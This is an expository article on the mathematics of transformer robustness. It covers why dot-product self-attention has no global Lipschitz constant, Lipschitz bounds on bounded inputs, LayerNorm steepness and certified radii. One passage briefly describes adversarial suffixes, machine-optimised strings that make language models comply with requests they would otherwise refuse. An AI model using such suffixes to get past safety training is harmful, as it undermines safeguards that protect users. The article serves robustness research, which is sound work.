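# Lipschitz properties of self-attention and the sensitivity of transformers to inserted tokens

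## Attention, Lipschitz constants and three ways to change an input

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of items, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image, and lets each item draw on the others through an operation called self-attention. Most large language models are transformers. Two findings about self-attention are relevant to how an outsider can disturb such a model. First, self-attention in its standard form is not Lipschitz, which means that no fixed number limits how steeply its output can change with its input. This is a theorem about changing the numbers in a sequence of fixed length. Second, experiments show that a few extra items in the input can receive most of a model's attention and change what it does next. These items lengthen the sequence, so seeing how far the two findings are connected requires careful definitions.

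### How a transformer processes tokens

A language model first splits text into tokens, which may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Each token in the vocabulary has its own row in a learned table. This row is the token's embedding, the vector the network starts with. Attention by itself does not account for word order, so Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), who introduced the transformer in *Attention Is All You Need*, added a vector encoding each token's position to its embedding.

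The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the design that *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes as standard, each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, and each block adds its output to the vector already there. The running total is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) treats it as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. At any depth, it equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model uses these scores to pick the next token.

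The feed-forward block works on each position separately, so attention is the only component that carries information from one position to another. A token inserted into a prompt can therefore affect other tokens only through attention, apart from shifting the positions of the tokens after it. Because this is true of every insertion attack, including those that fail, it cannot explain why some succeed. An explanation based on attention must identify something in how attention weighs tokens that makes the effect large.

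LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and offset to each entry. RMSNorm, a common variant, skips the subtraction and divides by the root mean square. Before the learned scale is applied, both give a vector with d entries a length of √d. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each block, whereas current models normalise the branch that the block reads, so each block's input has limited length but the residual stream does not. *Stochastic Rounding in Low-Precision Transformer Inference* (2026) points out that nothing rescales the stream itself in GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, so a disturbance that enters at one layer carries forward additively to the output.

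### One attention output in numbers

An attention block contains several heads, which run in parallel and add up their results. The original transformer had eight per block. Each head has three learned matrices that turn a token's vector into a query (what the token looks for), a key (what other tokens' queries match against) and a value (what the token passes on). For one token's query q and the key k_j of every token j, the head computes an attention score:

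s_j = q·k_j / √d_k

Here d_k is the number of entries in a key. Vaswani and colleagues divide by its square root because a dot product of two random vectors with d_k independent entries of unit variance has variance d_k, so longer keys would otherwise produce larger scores. The softmax then converts scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one:

p_j = exp(s_j) / Σ_i exp(s_i)

The head's output for that query is the weighted sum of the values, Σ_j p_j v_j.

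In this example, the tokens are "the", "cat" and "sat", and "sat" has the query (2, 0, 2, 0). Keys have four entries, so the divisor is √4 = 2.

| Token | Key | Score | exp(score) | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |
| cat | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| sat | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | (1, 1) |

The exponentials sum to 11.11, and dividing each by that total gives the weights. The output is 0.09·(0, 1) + 0.67·(1, 0) + 0.24·(1, 1) = (0.91, 0.33). "Cat" scores two points higher than "the", so it gets more than seven times the weight. Since the weights must sum to one, "cat" can gain weight only if the other tokens lose it. Queries and keys determine how much weight each token gets, and values determine what information the head takes from it. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable.

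Language models use masked attention, in which each token can attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The model sets the scores of later tokens to minus infinity, whose exponential is zero. In the example, "sat" can attend to all three tokens, while "the" can attend only to itself. Adding a string after a request therefore leaves the model's internal vectors for the request unchanged, and affects only the vectors at the string's own positions and later ones.

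### Lipschitz constants and the Jacobian

A function f is Lipschitz if some number L satisfies

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L·‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs x and x′, where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The smallest such L is the global Lipschitz constant. The function x² has none on the whole number line, because its slope 2x grows without limit, but on the interval from −3 to 3 its constant is 6. Standard attention resembles x² in this respect: Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that it has no constant over all inputs, although it has one on any bounded set.

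The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of each output coordinate with respect to each input coordinate, describes how steep a function is at a single input. Its norm, the largest factor by which it stretches any vector, is the local Lipschitz constant at that input. For a differentiable Lipschitz function on the whole space, the global Lipschitz constant is the supremum of the local ones.

The Jacobian of the softmax has p_i(1 − p_i) on the diagonal and −p_i·p_j elsewhere. Raising the score of "cat" from 2 to 2.1 should raise its weight by about 0.1 × 0.67 × 0.33 = 0.022, and the exact calculation gives the same figure. The norm of the whole matrix at those three scores is 0.37. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) show in their review, *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, that it never exceeds 1/2. Because the softmax's steepness is bounded, any unlimited steepness in attention has to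 come from the products around it. A score multiplies a query by a key, the output multiplies weights by values, and all of these depend on the input.

Networks are chains of functions, and constants multiply along a chain. If f has constant L₁ and g has constant L₂, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(x′))‖ ≤ L₂·‖f(x) − f(x′)‖ ≤ L₂·L₁·‖x − x′‖.

The Lipschitz constant of a sum of two functions is at most the sum of their constants, so a residual block x + f(x) has a constant of at most 1 + L₁, where L₁ is the constant of f. Twenty such blocks with L₁ = 1 have a combined bound of 2²⁰, about a million. The true constant may be far lower, because the network reaches this bound only if the direction each block stretches most is also the direction the next block stretches most.

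### The smoothness account

Researchers first used these tools to explain attacks on image classifiers. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, trace the subject to two independent groups. Battista Biggio and colleagues treated the evasion of a classifier as a security problem. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image's pixels that would make a network misclassify it. They found a barely visible one for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples. Random noise did much less harm. On handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images hardly readable but left accuracy at 51%, while optimised distortions of about 0.06 reduced it to zero.

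Their explanation was that the network could be steep, meaning that a small change in the input could cause a large change in the output. They bounded the Lipschitz constant of each layer of AlexNet, an influential image classifier, getting eight bounds between 2.75 and 11. These multiply to about 793,000, even without the network's normalisation layers. This bound allows a change of length 0.001 in the input to move the output by nearly 800.

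Whether such a movement alters the answer depends on the margin M, the gap between the score of the chosen class and that of the runner-up. Write F for the map from inputs to class scores, L for its Lipschitz constant, y for the chosen class, j for any other class, δ for the change to the input, and Δ for the resulting change in the scores. Then

F_y(x + δ) − F_j(x + δ) = F_y(x) − F_j(x) + Δ_y − Δ_j

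≥ M − √2·‖Δ‖ ≥ M − √2·L·‖δ‖.

The √2 appears because two entries of a vector of length r can differ by at most √2·r, which happens when they are equal and opposite and all other entries are zero. The right-hand side is positive as long as ‖δ‖ is below M/(√2·L), so no change smaller than this, the certified radius, can alter the answer. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) gives the result in this form. With a margin of 3 and a constant of 10, the radius is 0.21. The radius depends only on the ratio of the margin to the constant, so multiplying every score by ten raises both tenfold and leaves the radius unchanged.

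The smoothness account generalises from here to any architecture, explaining attacks by how steeply a network's output changes relative to its margins. By the formula, a small Lipschitz constant with a large margin rules out small attacks, but a large constant does not prove that an attack exists, as Szegedy and colleagues cautioned about their own figures. They also conceded that the bounds do not explain why an adversarial example made for one network often fools another.

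Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much the bounds overstate the danger. For a convolutional image classifier with ordinary training, the bound from multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants was about 40 times their estimate of the true global constant. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the smallest successful changes found by an attack algorithm had a median size of 0.97. Nearly all of this gap came from the multiplication. The attacks were only 1.8 times as large as a radius based on the estimated local constant, so steepness near the input tracked vulnerability fairly well in this network. When they trained the classifier to enlarge its certified radius, the median rose to 1.02, above the 0.97 median for successful attacks on the ordinary version.

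A larger network for recognising house numbers gave similar results. Under attacks of size 0.5, the version with this training kept 55% accuracy, against 21% for a version with standard regularisation, but it lost about two percentage points on clean images. This is better evidence for the account than a large bound is, because the researchers changed steepness and margin and the attacks became harder. The training changes both at once, so the result does not separate their effects.

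Early experiments also support the phrase "whatever the architecture". Szegedy and colleagues reduced a classifier with no hidden layers to zero accuracy with an average distortion of 0.062, and did the same to a network with two hidden layers with 0.058. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) objects that people had often read such results as a flaw specific to deep networks, when linear classifiers have the same problem. An explanation based on attention faces the same objection, so it has to predict something that steepness in general does not.

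### Nudging, replacing and inserting

The certified radius limits ‖δ‖, the size of a change, so it applies only to changes whose size is defined. A transformer's input of n tokens with d entries each is an n × d table of numbers, and there are three ways to change it.

Nudging changes the entries of one or more rows by any amount, however small. An attacker can do this to an image, whose pixel values vary almost continuously, but an attacker who can only type text cannot, because every row must be the embedding of a token in the vocabulary.

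Replacing one token with another keeps the table's shape and changes the input by the distance between the old and new embeddings. This distance cannot be arbitrarily small, because every vocabulary has a closest pair of distinct embeddings. A certificate covers a replacement only if its radius exceeds the distance between the old and new embeddings.

Inserting a token turns a table of n rows into one of n + 1, so the difference between the two tables is undefined, and so is its norm. Padding the shorter table with a row of zeros makes subtraction possible, but the result depends on where that row goes. Suppose an attacker inserts a token x in front of the sequence a, b, c. If the zeros go at the front, the two tables differ only in the row for x. If the zeros go at the end, a is compared with x, b with a, c with b, and zero with c, so every row counts as changed even though the attacker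 added only one token.

A Lipschitz constant can be defined with any distance between inputs, not only one that comes from a norm. *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance* (Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher, 2025) uses two distances that allow for changes of length. Levenshtein distance counts the replacements, insertions and deletions needed to turn one sequence into another, so every insertion has size 1, whichever token it adds. The ERP distance applies to sequences of real vectors. It measures an insertion by the norm of the inserted vector and a replacement by the norm of the difference. Without further argument, a network's Euclidean constant gives no constant for either distance, and a constant for one gives none for the other. Abad Rocamora and colleagues therefore had to derive new constants for their convolutional text classifiers.

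The best-known attack on language models inserts a short machine-optimised string after a request to make the model comply when it would otherwise refuse. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) calls this string an adversarial suffix. If each token counts as one unit, adding a twenty-token suffix produces an input at Levenshtein distance 20 from the original request, and so does adding a harmless sentence of the same length.

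## Why dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant

Kim and colleagues prove that dot-product attention has no global Lipschitz constant by finding a family of inputs for which one entry of the Jacobian grows without limit. They write out the proof for tokens that are single numbers, and the proof for vectors follows the same steps.

### The proof with one number per token

Let the tokens be numbers x_1, …, x_N, stacked in a column X. Token i has the query w_Q·x_i and token j has the key w_K·x_j, so the attention score is a·x_i·x_j, where a = w_Q·w_K is a fixed number other than zero. The value projection only multiplies the result by a constant, so the proof leaves it out. What remains is the function

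f(X) = softmax(a·XXᵀ)·X,

where the softmax acts on each row of the N × N table of scores. Row i of the output is

f_i = Σ_j p_ij·x_j, with p_ij = exp(a·x_i·x_j) / Σ_k exp(a·x_i·x_k).

This is a weighted average of the tokens, so it always lies between the smallest and the largest of them.

Suppose that x_i changes slightly. Its own output f_i changes for three reasons, because x_i serves as a value, as a query and as a key. As a value, it contributes p_ii to the slope. As a query, it raises the score of every token j at the rate a·x_j, and by the softmax Jacobian the weight p_ij then changes at the rate a·p_ij·(x_j − f_i). Multiplying each of these rates by x_j and adding them up gives

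a·(Σ_j p_ij·x_j² − f_i²) = a·Var_i.

Var_i is the variance of the tokens under the attention weights, meaning the variance of a random draw that picks token j with probability p_ij. Finally, as a key, x_i raises its own score at the additional rate a·x_i, which adds a·p_ii·x_i·(x_i − f_i). The diagonal entry of the Jacobian is the sum of the three:

J_ii = p_ii + a·Var_i + a·p_ii·x_i·(x_i − f_i).

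The middle term grows with the square of the distance between tokens because that distance contributes two factors. When the query changes, the gap between two tokens' scores changes faster if the tokens are far apart, and shifting weight from one to the other moves the average further.

The variance is large only if distant tokens keep a substantial share of the weight, and usually they do not. If x_i is 1, a is 1 and the other tokens are 100 and −100, nearly all the weight goes to 100 and the variance is close to zero. Kim and colleagues avoid this by setting x_i to zero. Every score is then zero, whatever the other tokens are, so every weight is 1/N. The third term vanishes as well, which leaves

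J_ii = 1/N + a·Var,

where Var is now the ordinary variance of the N tokens. Moving the other tokens further apart makes it as large as one likes. If a is negative, the entry falls towards minus infinity instead. The norm of a matrix is at least the size of its largest entry, so no finite L can bound the Jacobian everywhere.

For tokens 0, s and −s with a = 1, the mean is zero and the variance is 2s²/3, so the entry is 1/3 + 2s²/3. The last column below gives the exact output for the first token after that token changes from 0 to 0.01. The output before the change is 0.

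| s | Slope at zero | Output after a nudge of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 67 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 6,667 | 57.5 |

In the last row, extrapolating from the slope alone would give 66.7. The actual output is lower because the softmax has already begun to saturate, with 67% of the weight on the token at 100 and 9% on the one at −100. The output can never exceed 100, so the steep region must be narrow. Its width is roughly 1/s, which shrinks as the slope increases.

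For vector tokens, the variance becomes a covariance matrix, whose diagonal entries are variances that can grow without limit. The result holds for every p-norm, including the Euclidean norm, and for several heads, whose outputs the layer combines linearly. *A Limit Theory of Foundation Models* (2026) uses the same general Jacobian. Kim and colleagues also used an optimiser to search for inputs that maximise the norm of the Jacobian in a trained attention layer. The norm kept rising throughout the search.

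### What the theorem covers

In the proof, the token that moves is the one whose query is at work. The other tokens have far less leverage at that point. Moving the token at s by 0.01 changes the first token's output by only 0.0033, because with uniform weights each token contributes a third of its own change. With one number per token, this limit is general. For j ≠ i, the Jacobian entry is

J_ij = p_ij + a·p_ij·x_i·(x_j − f_i) = p_ij·(1 + log p_ij + H_i),

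where H_i = −Σ_k p_ik·log p_ik is the entropy of the weights. The second form follows because a score equals the logarithm of its weight plus a constant. Entropy is at most log N, so the entry never exceeds 1 + log N, however far apart the tokens are.

This limit does not apply to vectors, because a token can match a query along one direction and carry a large value along another. Take the tokens (1, 0), (0, s) and (0, −s), with plain dot products as scores. The first token places 21% of its attention weight on each of the other two. Moving the second token slightly along the first axis raises its score, which moves the first token's output along the second axis at a rate of about 0.21·s. This rate also has no upper limit, but in this example it grows in proportion to s rather than s².

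Either way, the tokens must be free to move arbitrarily far apart. Attention does have a Lipschitz constant on bounded inputs of fixed length (*A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks*, 2026), but Kim and colleagues stress that knowing the constant exists gives no information about its size. Castin, Ablin and Peyré note in *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) that the proof implies that the constant grows at least quadratically with the radius of the region, as in the table above.

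The theorem holds even for short inputs, since the example has three tokens throughout and only their values change. Luo and colleagues, however, attribute the theorem in one passage to unbounded sequence length.

The proof does not involve inserting tokens. It shows that the derivative can grow without bound where a query is zero, and a zero query gives every key a score of zero. A token added to a sequence of N tokens therefore gets a weight of exactly 1/(N + 1) from that query, the same as every other token, whatever its key. Attention capture needs a query that responds to differences between keys, so it requires a separate argument.

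Many transformers add a learned constant, called a bias, to each query and key, but this does not give attention a global Lipschitz constant. A zero token no longer has a zero query, but the query w_Q·x_i + b_Q is still zero at x_i = −b_Q/w_Q, where the weights are again uniform. The key's bias adds the same amount to the rate at which every score changes, and the softmax ignores a shift common to all scores, so the slope again contains a·Var. Kim and colleagues make the same argument for vectors whenever the query matrix has full rank, as almost every matrix does.

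### Scoring by distance

The difficulty arises because a token with a zero query weights all others equally, no matter how far away they are. Kim and colleagues therefore propose L2 attention, which computes weights from the distance between query and key:

p_ij ∝ exp(−‖q_i − k_j‖² / √d_k).

Here ∝ means the head divides these numbers by their sum to get the weights. Expanding the square gives −‖q_i‖² + 2·q_i·k_j − ‖k_j‖². The first term is the same for every key and cancels in the softmax, so L2 attention is equivalent to dot-product attention with each score doubled and ‖k_j‖² subtracted, which penalizes long keys.

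Replacing dot products with squared distances does not guarantee a global Lipschitz constant if queries and keys come from different matrices. Suppose that tokens are single numbers, that a query is twice its token, and that keys and values equal their tokens. For the tokens t, 3t and 3t, the first query is 2t, which is at distance t from every key. The weights are therefore 1/3 each, and the slope of the first output with respect to the second token is 1/3 − 4t²/9. This is about −4,444 at t = 100, and its magnitude grows without limit as t increases. Kim and colleagues prove that the slope is also unbounded whenever the key matrix has full rank and differs from the query matrix.

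They therefore use one matrix for both queries and keys. Each token's key then equals its query, which gives the token the highest possible score with itself, and other tokens get much weight only if they are close to it. For the tokens 0, s and −s with a shared weight of 1, the diagonal entry of the Jacobian for the token at 0 is 1.42 at s = 1, 1.25 at s = 2 and 1.00 at s = 10.

The general bound relies on the same effect. A token at distance z from the query has a weight proportional to exp(−z²), if the distance absorbs the scaling factor, and this shrinks much faster than z² grows. Kim and colleagues show that the weighted average of the squared distances can never exceed the number c that solves

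c·exp(c + 1) = N − 1.

For three tokens c is about 0.46, and for a thousand it is about 4.4. c grows with the number of tokens N because many tokens at a moderate distance can together outweigh the token at distance zero. This happens once z² falls below about log N. This average bounds the variance term.

The resulting bound on the Lipschitz constant grows as log N in the maximum norm, which measures a vector by its largest entry, and as √N·log N in the Euclidean norm. Both bounds depend on the norms of the weight matrices but not on the magnitude of the inputs. The proof also requires multiplying the head's output by a matrix built from the shared weights. A numerical search for the inputs where the head is steepest supported the log N rate in the maximum norm. In the Euclidean norm, the greatest steepness it found also grew only about as fast as log N, so the factor √N may be an artefact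 of the proof.

Kim and colleagues tested the effect of these changes in 2021 on small transformers that predicted the next character in the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text. When they tuned the learning rate for each model, L2 attention with separate query and key matrices performed about as well as dot-product attention. Sharing the matrices made the predictions slightly worse. They remained worse even when the shared version had as many parameters as the original, so the constraint itself seems to be responsible.

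They also trained models with a fixed learning rate. In a third version, they divided L2 attention by the bound on its Lipschitz constant to bring that constant below 1, because a residual block x + f(x) is invertible if f has a Lipschitz constant below 1. The table gives the best test loss.

| Layers | Dot-product attention | L2 attention, shared weights | L2 attention divided by its bound |
|---|---|---|---|
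| 2 | 1.061 | 1.168 | 1.246 |
| 6 | 1.021 | 1.023 | 1.103 |
| 10 | 1.025 | 1.019 | 1.072 |
| 12 | failed to train | 1.008 | 1.060 |
| 18 | failed to train | 1.034 | 1.031 |

L2 attention was clearly worse in the shallowest models, but it trained stably at depths where dot-product attention failed. Its best loss, 1.008, was slightly better than dot-product attention's best, 1.017 with eight layers. These models were tiny by current standards, and the experiments measured loss and training stability and included no attacks. Researchers who took up the idea also wanted stability. *ViTGAN* (2021) used L2 attention with shared weights in the part of an image generator that judges whether images are real, and some later transformers replace every component with a Lipschitz one.

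### Layer normalisation and its steep point

The proof lets tokens move arbitrarily far apart, but in a transformer, normalisation limits the length of the tokens that reach attention and therefore the distance between them. Castin and colleagues point out that this limit on length depends only on the normalisation's learned parameters.

Normalisation prevents large distances between tokens but still allows zero queries. With RMSNorm, a token's vector has a fixed, nonzero length before the learned scale is applied. But a head's query matrix usually maps this vector to one with far fewer dimensions, so it sends some directions to zero, and a normalised token can point in one of them. Attention is then uniform, as in the proof, but the variance of the other tokens is bounded.

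LayerNorm, the normalisation step, also becomes steep when a token's entries are nearly equal. It divides by their standard deviation σ, so its slope is roughly the learned scale divided by σ. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) illustrates this with three-entry vectors. LayerNorm gives the same output for (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) because the second is a scaled copy of the first. The vector (100, 100, 100) is long, but its entries are all equal, so the formula divides zero by zero.

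Near a vector whose entries are all equal, such as (100, 100, 100), tiny changes to the input can greatly change LayerNorm's output. With a learned scale of 1, LayerNorm turns (100.001, 100, 100) into (1.41, −0.71, −0.71) and (100, 100.001, 100) into (−0.71, 1.41, −0.71). The inputs are 0.0014 apart and the outputs are 3 apart, a ratio of about 2,100. Making both changes ten times smaller leaves the outputs the same, so the ratio grows tenfold. RMSNorm is similarly sensitive near the zero vector, because it divides by the root mean square.

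*LipsFormer* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2023) concludes that LayerNorm is not Lipschitz, whereas Kim and colleagues prove that it is, because they analyse different formulas. Qi and colleagues divide by σ, while Kim and colleagues divide by √(σ² + ε), where ε is a small positive constant that practical implementations add to prevent division by zero. *Mitigating Transformer Overconfidence via Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) makes this distinction explicit. With ε included, the slope cannot exceed the largest learned scale divided by √ε, a bound that Pethick also uses in *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026). LayerNorm then has a Lipschitz constant, but it may be very large. For example, with ε = 10⁻⁶, the value in *Power law graph attention* (2026), and a learned scale of 1, the bound is 1,000.

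Whether a model operates near this limit depends on how much the entries of its tokens vary. Buehlmaier scaled the inputs of a small transformer block, with 32 entries per token, by factors as small as 0.003. The block's local Lipschitz constant rose from 0.24 to 981, roughly in inverse proportion to the smallest standard deviation of any token. In this kind of model, the block receives the sum of a running state and a fixed encoding of the input. When Buehlmaier shrank only the state, the constant levelled off near 4. To support treating normalisation layers as Lipschitz in the relevant range, *ModHiFi* (2025) measured the size of the smallest vectors entering each layer on 100 samples from Alpaca, a set of instructions for language models. Neither measurement involved an attacker trying to bring a token close to the steep point.

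Although the theorem shows that attention alone has no global Lipschitz constant, attention preceded by normalisation with a positive ε does have one for inputs of a fixed length. The normalisation has a finite constant, and its outputs lie in a bounded region, where attention has a finite constant too. Many current language models use a feed-forward block called SwiGLU, which multiplies two functions of its input and so also grows steeper without limit on unbounded inputs. Pethick finds that both attention and SwiGLU need normalised inputs for a Lipschitz guarantee.

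## How steep attention is on bounded inputs

Normalisation keeps every token entering an attention layer within some distance R of the origin, and attention has a finite Lipschitz constant on these inputs. Castin and colleagues give upper and lower bounds on this constant for sequences of n tokens.

Their formulas use the value matrix V and a matrix A that combines the query matrix, the key matrix and the divisor √d_k, so that token i's query and token j's key have the attention score x_jᵀ·A·x_i. The norms of V and A are written ‖V‖ and ‖A‖. Since no token is longer than R, no score exceeds ‖A‖R² in absolute value. The bounds depend on R only through this product, because doubling every token changes the scores exactly as multiplying A by four does. With RMSNorm, one can set R to 1 by absorbing the learned scale and the length √d into the weight matrices.

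### An upper bound that grows with √n

For unmasked attention, the Lipschitz constant L on the ball satisfies

L ≤ √3·‖V‖·√(‖A‖²R⁴·(4n + 1) + n).

The bound for masked attention has n + 1 in place of 4n + 1, and the proof in the paper's appendix gives n + 1 for unmasked attention too. Either bound roughly doubles when the sequence length quadruples.

The √n comes from counting how many outputs one token can affect. Suppose the tokens change by ε_1, …, ε_n, with a combined length of 1. As in the one-number case, the output at position i changes for three reasons, each with a limited effect. All three limits include a factor of ‖V‖, which is omitted here.

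- The query at position i changes. This contributes at most ‖A‖R²·‖ε_i‖, because the variance of points in a ball of radius R is at most R².
- The values change. This contributes the weighted average of the ε_j, which is at most 1.
- The keys change. This contributes at most ‖A‖R²·√(Σ_j p_ij·‖ε_j‖²), which is at most ‖A‖R².

The Euclidean norm sums squares over all positions. The squared query effects sum to at most ‖A‖²R⁴, since each token supplies the query at only one position. But the same token can serve as a value and a key for all n positions, so the sums of the squared value and key effects can reach n and n·‖A‖²R⁴, respectively. The query effect, which makes attention non-Lipschitz on unbounded inputs, therefore doesn't contribute to the growth with sequence length.

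### One token against all the others

To show that √n is the right rate, Castin and colleagues construct inputs from one lone token and n − 1 identical copies of another. They take an eigenvector of A, a direction that A only stretches or flips. If A flips it, they place the lone token at distance R from the origin along this direction and the copies at distance R on the opposite side. If A stretches it, they place the copies halfway between the origin and the lone token. In both cases, each copy's attention score is higher for the lone token than for any other copy.

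Let γ be either the size of A's most negative eigenvalue or an eighth of its largest positive one, whichever is greater. With V set to the identity matrix, they prove that

L ≥ √(n − 1) / (1 + (n − 1)·exp(−2γR²)).

Each copy gives the lone token an attention weight of 1/(1 + (n − 1)·exp(−2γR²)). Moving the lone token moves each of the n − 1 outputs by at least this fraction of the distance, and n − 1 equal movements have a combined length √(n − 1) times that of one. When n is at most 1 + exp(2γR²), the weight is at least a half, so the Lipschitz constant is at least √(n − 1)/2.

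The bound leaves out the key effect, which can be much larger. Suppose the tokens are single numbers with the score −x_i·x_j, and one token is at 2 while all the others are at −2, so that ‖A‖R² and γR² both equal 4. If each of the others gives the lone token attention weight p, moving the lone token changes each of their outputs at the rate p·(1 + 8(1 − p)), where the 1 comes from the value effect and the 8(1 − p) from the key effect.

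| Other tokens | Weight p on the lone token | Slope at one position | Slope over all these positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.997 | 1.02 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.968 | 1.22 | 12.2 |
| 1,000 | 0.749 | 2.25 | 71 |
| 10,000 | 0.230 | 1.64 | 164 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 | 0.03 | 27 |

At first the total grows like √n, because the lone token has nearly all the weight. The total then grows faster, because the weight becomes sensitive to the lone token's key. Eventually the other tokens outnumber the lone token so heavily that little of their attention weight goes to it, and the total falls. With 1,000 other tokens, the smaller form of the upper bound is 226, about three times the slope in the table.

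### A bound that does not depend on length

The total in this example falls again, so a bound that keeps growing with √n must become too loose for very long sequences. Castin and colleagues therefore give a second bound that does not depend on n. They treat a sequence as a distribution in which each of the n tokens has mass 1/n, and measure changes by the Wasserstein distance. This is the square root of the smallest average squared distance that the mass must travel to turn one distribution into the other.

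For example, turning the tokens 0, 0, 0 into 0, 0, 0, 4 means moving a quarter of the mass by a distance of 4. The average squared distance is 16/4 = 4, so the Wasserstein distance is 2. The Euclidean distance is undefined here because the sequences have different lengths. The Wasserstein distance ignores token order, as does unmasked attention. For masked attention, Castin and colleagues attach a position to each token and forbid mass to move between positions. Two sequences with different sets of positions are then infinitely far apart, so the masked bound does not limit the effect of an insertion that changes those positions.

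In the Wasserstein distance, attention on the ball has a constant of at most

‖V‖·(1 + 3‖A‖R²)·exp(2‖A‖R²),

a result that follows from earlier calculations by Geshkovski and colleagues. Castin and colleagues show that the Euclidean constant for any fixed n can never be larger than the Wasserstein one, so the bound covers sequences of every length. The exponential is the largest possible ratio between two weights given by the same query, since all scores lie between −‖A‖R² and ‖A‖R².

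In the example with one token at 2, this bound is about 38,800. It is smaller than the original form of the first bound only above 7.7 million tokens. But some exponential growth is unavoidable. When n is about exp(2γR²), half of each copy's attention weight goes to the lone token. The slope at each copy's position is then about γR²/2, and combining the slopes across these positions multiplies this by √n = exp(γR²). The constant is therefore at least about ½·γR²·exp(γR²).

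Sequences of this length do not occur in practice. On text, Castin and colleagues found values of γR² between roughly 100 and 1,000 in GPT-2 and BERT, an early language model from Google. Even at 100, exp(2γR²) is about 10⁸⁷. They conclude that the √n bound is the relevant one for real models.

### What capture adds to steepness

A third result covers sequences of fixed length n whose tokens all have large norms. Castin and colleagues multiply every token in a sequence by a growing factor R. The gaps between scores grow with R², so nearly all of each query's attention weight eventually goes to its highest-scoring token. Unless two tokens tie for the highest score, the local Lipschitz constant settles at or below ‖V‖·√n as R grows. Ties occur for the zero queries used in the proof that attention is not Lipschitz, but a sequence drawn at random from the ball has probability zero of containing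 a tie.

In this limit, each output is a copy of one token's value. Moving a token by δ moves the output of every position that attends to it by V·δ and leaves the other outputs unchanged. If every position attends to a different token, the layer magnifies changes by a factor of at most ‖V‖. If c positions attend to the same token, moving that token changes all c outputs by the same vector, so the total change is √c times as long as the change in one output. Castin and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz constant grows as √n when a fixed fraction of the n positions attend to one token.

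This is attention capture, and it makes the layer steep only in a limited sense. Each captured output follows the token without magnifying its movement, apart from the stretch in V. The √n appears because the norm adds up over all positions. A language model, however, predicts the next token from the final position alone. Applied to one position, the three limits in the proof of the upper bound give

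‖V‖·(1 + 2‖A‖R²),

whatever the length of the sequence. In the example above this is 9, while the largest slope at one position is about 2.5. Nor does a √n build up through the positions that later layers read: if no token moves further than r, no output of the layer moves further than this constant times r.

The bound for one position can still be large. An eigenvalue of A is never larger in size than ‖A‖, so a γR² of 100 to 1,000 makes 1 + 2‖A‖R² at least 200 to 2,000. A large movement at the final position must then come from shifts in attention weight, which need at least two tokens with a substantial share of it. If one token already has nearly all the weight, moving it slightly causes no such shift, so attention is locally stable there and steep where the weight is still divided between tokens.

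### Measurements on BERT and GPT-2

Castin and colleagues also measured the local Lipschitz constant of whole attention layers, each with 12 heads. They fed the models passages from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles, recorded the vectors entering a layer, and estimated the norm of the layer's Jacobian by repeatedly applying the Jacobian and its transpose to a vector. They used ten passages of each even length from 2 to 100 tokens.

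On ordinary text, the constant grew roughly as n^(1/4) in BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights, well short of the worst-case rate of √n. Going from 10 to 100 tokens multiplies n^(1/4) by 1.8 and √n by 3.2. The growth appeared with and without masking, in both text collections and at every depth tested.

They then looked for inputs that would reach the worst-case rate. Optimising the local constant directly gave poor results, so they used one token against n − 1 copies of another, built from an eigenvector of one head. This produced √n growth. For BERT, the constructed tokens were about as long as those from real text, at 15.5 and 21.5 in the two layers shown. For the random GPT-2, they needed tokens of length 100, against 27.7 in real text, and shorter ones gave slower growth. They placed these vectors directly at the input of the attention layer, without searching for a text that would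 produce them.

In the trained GPT-2, by contrast, the Lipschitz constant could grow faster than √n on ordinary text, because longer passages also had token vectors with larger norms after LayerNorm. Castin and colleagues attribute this to GPT-2's learned position vectors. This growth does not contradict the bound, which assumes a fixed R.

One way to test the explanation of √n is to limit the total attention each token receives. Sinkhorn normalisation does this by rescaling the attention weights until those each token receives sum to one, as the weights it gives already do. For heads normalised this way, Pethick obtains a Lipschitz bound on bounded inputs that does not depend on sequence length.

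### Bounds that use the attention weights

The bounds so far depend on the size of the tokens and the weight matrices, but not on how a head distributes its attention on a given input. To account for that distribution, we need to know how steep the softmax is at given attention weights.

Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proves that 1/2, the limit that Luo and colleagues also found, is the exact Lipschitz constant of the softmax in every p-norm. Many earlier papers had used 1, and one had used 1/4. The proof starts from the softmax Jacobian. The entries in row i have absolute values that add up to

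p_i·(1 − p_i) + Σ_{j≠i} p_i·p_j = 2·p_i·(1 − p_i),

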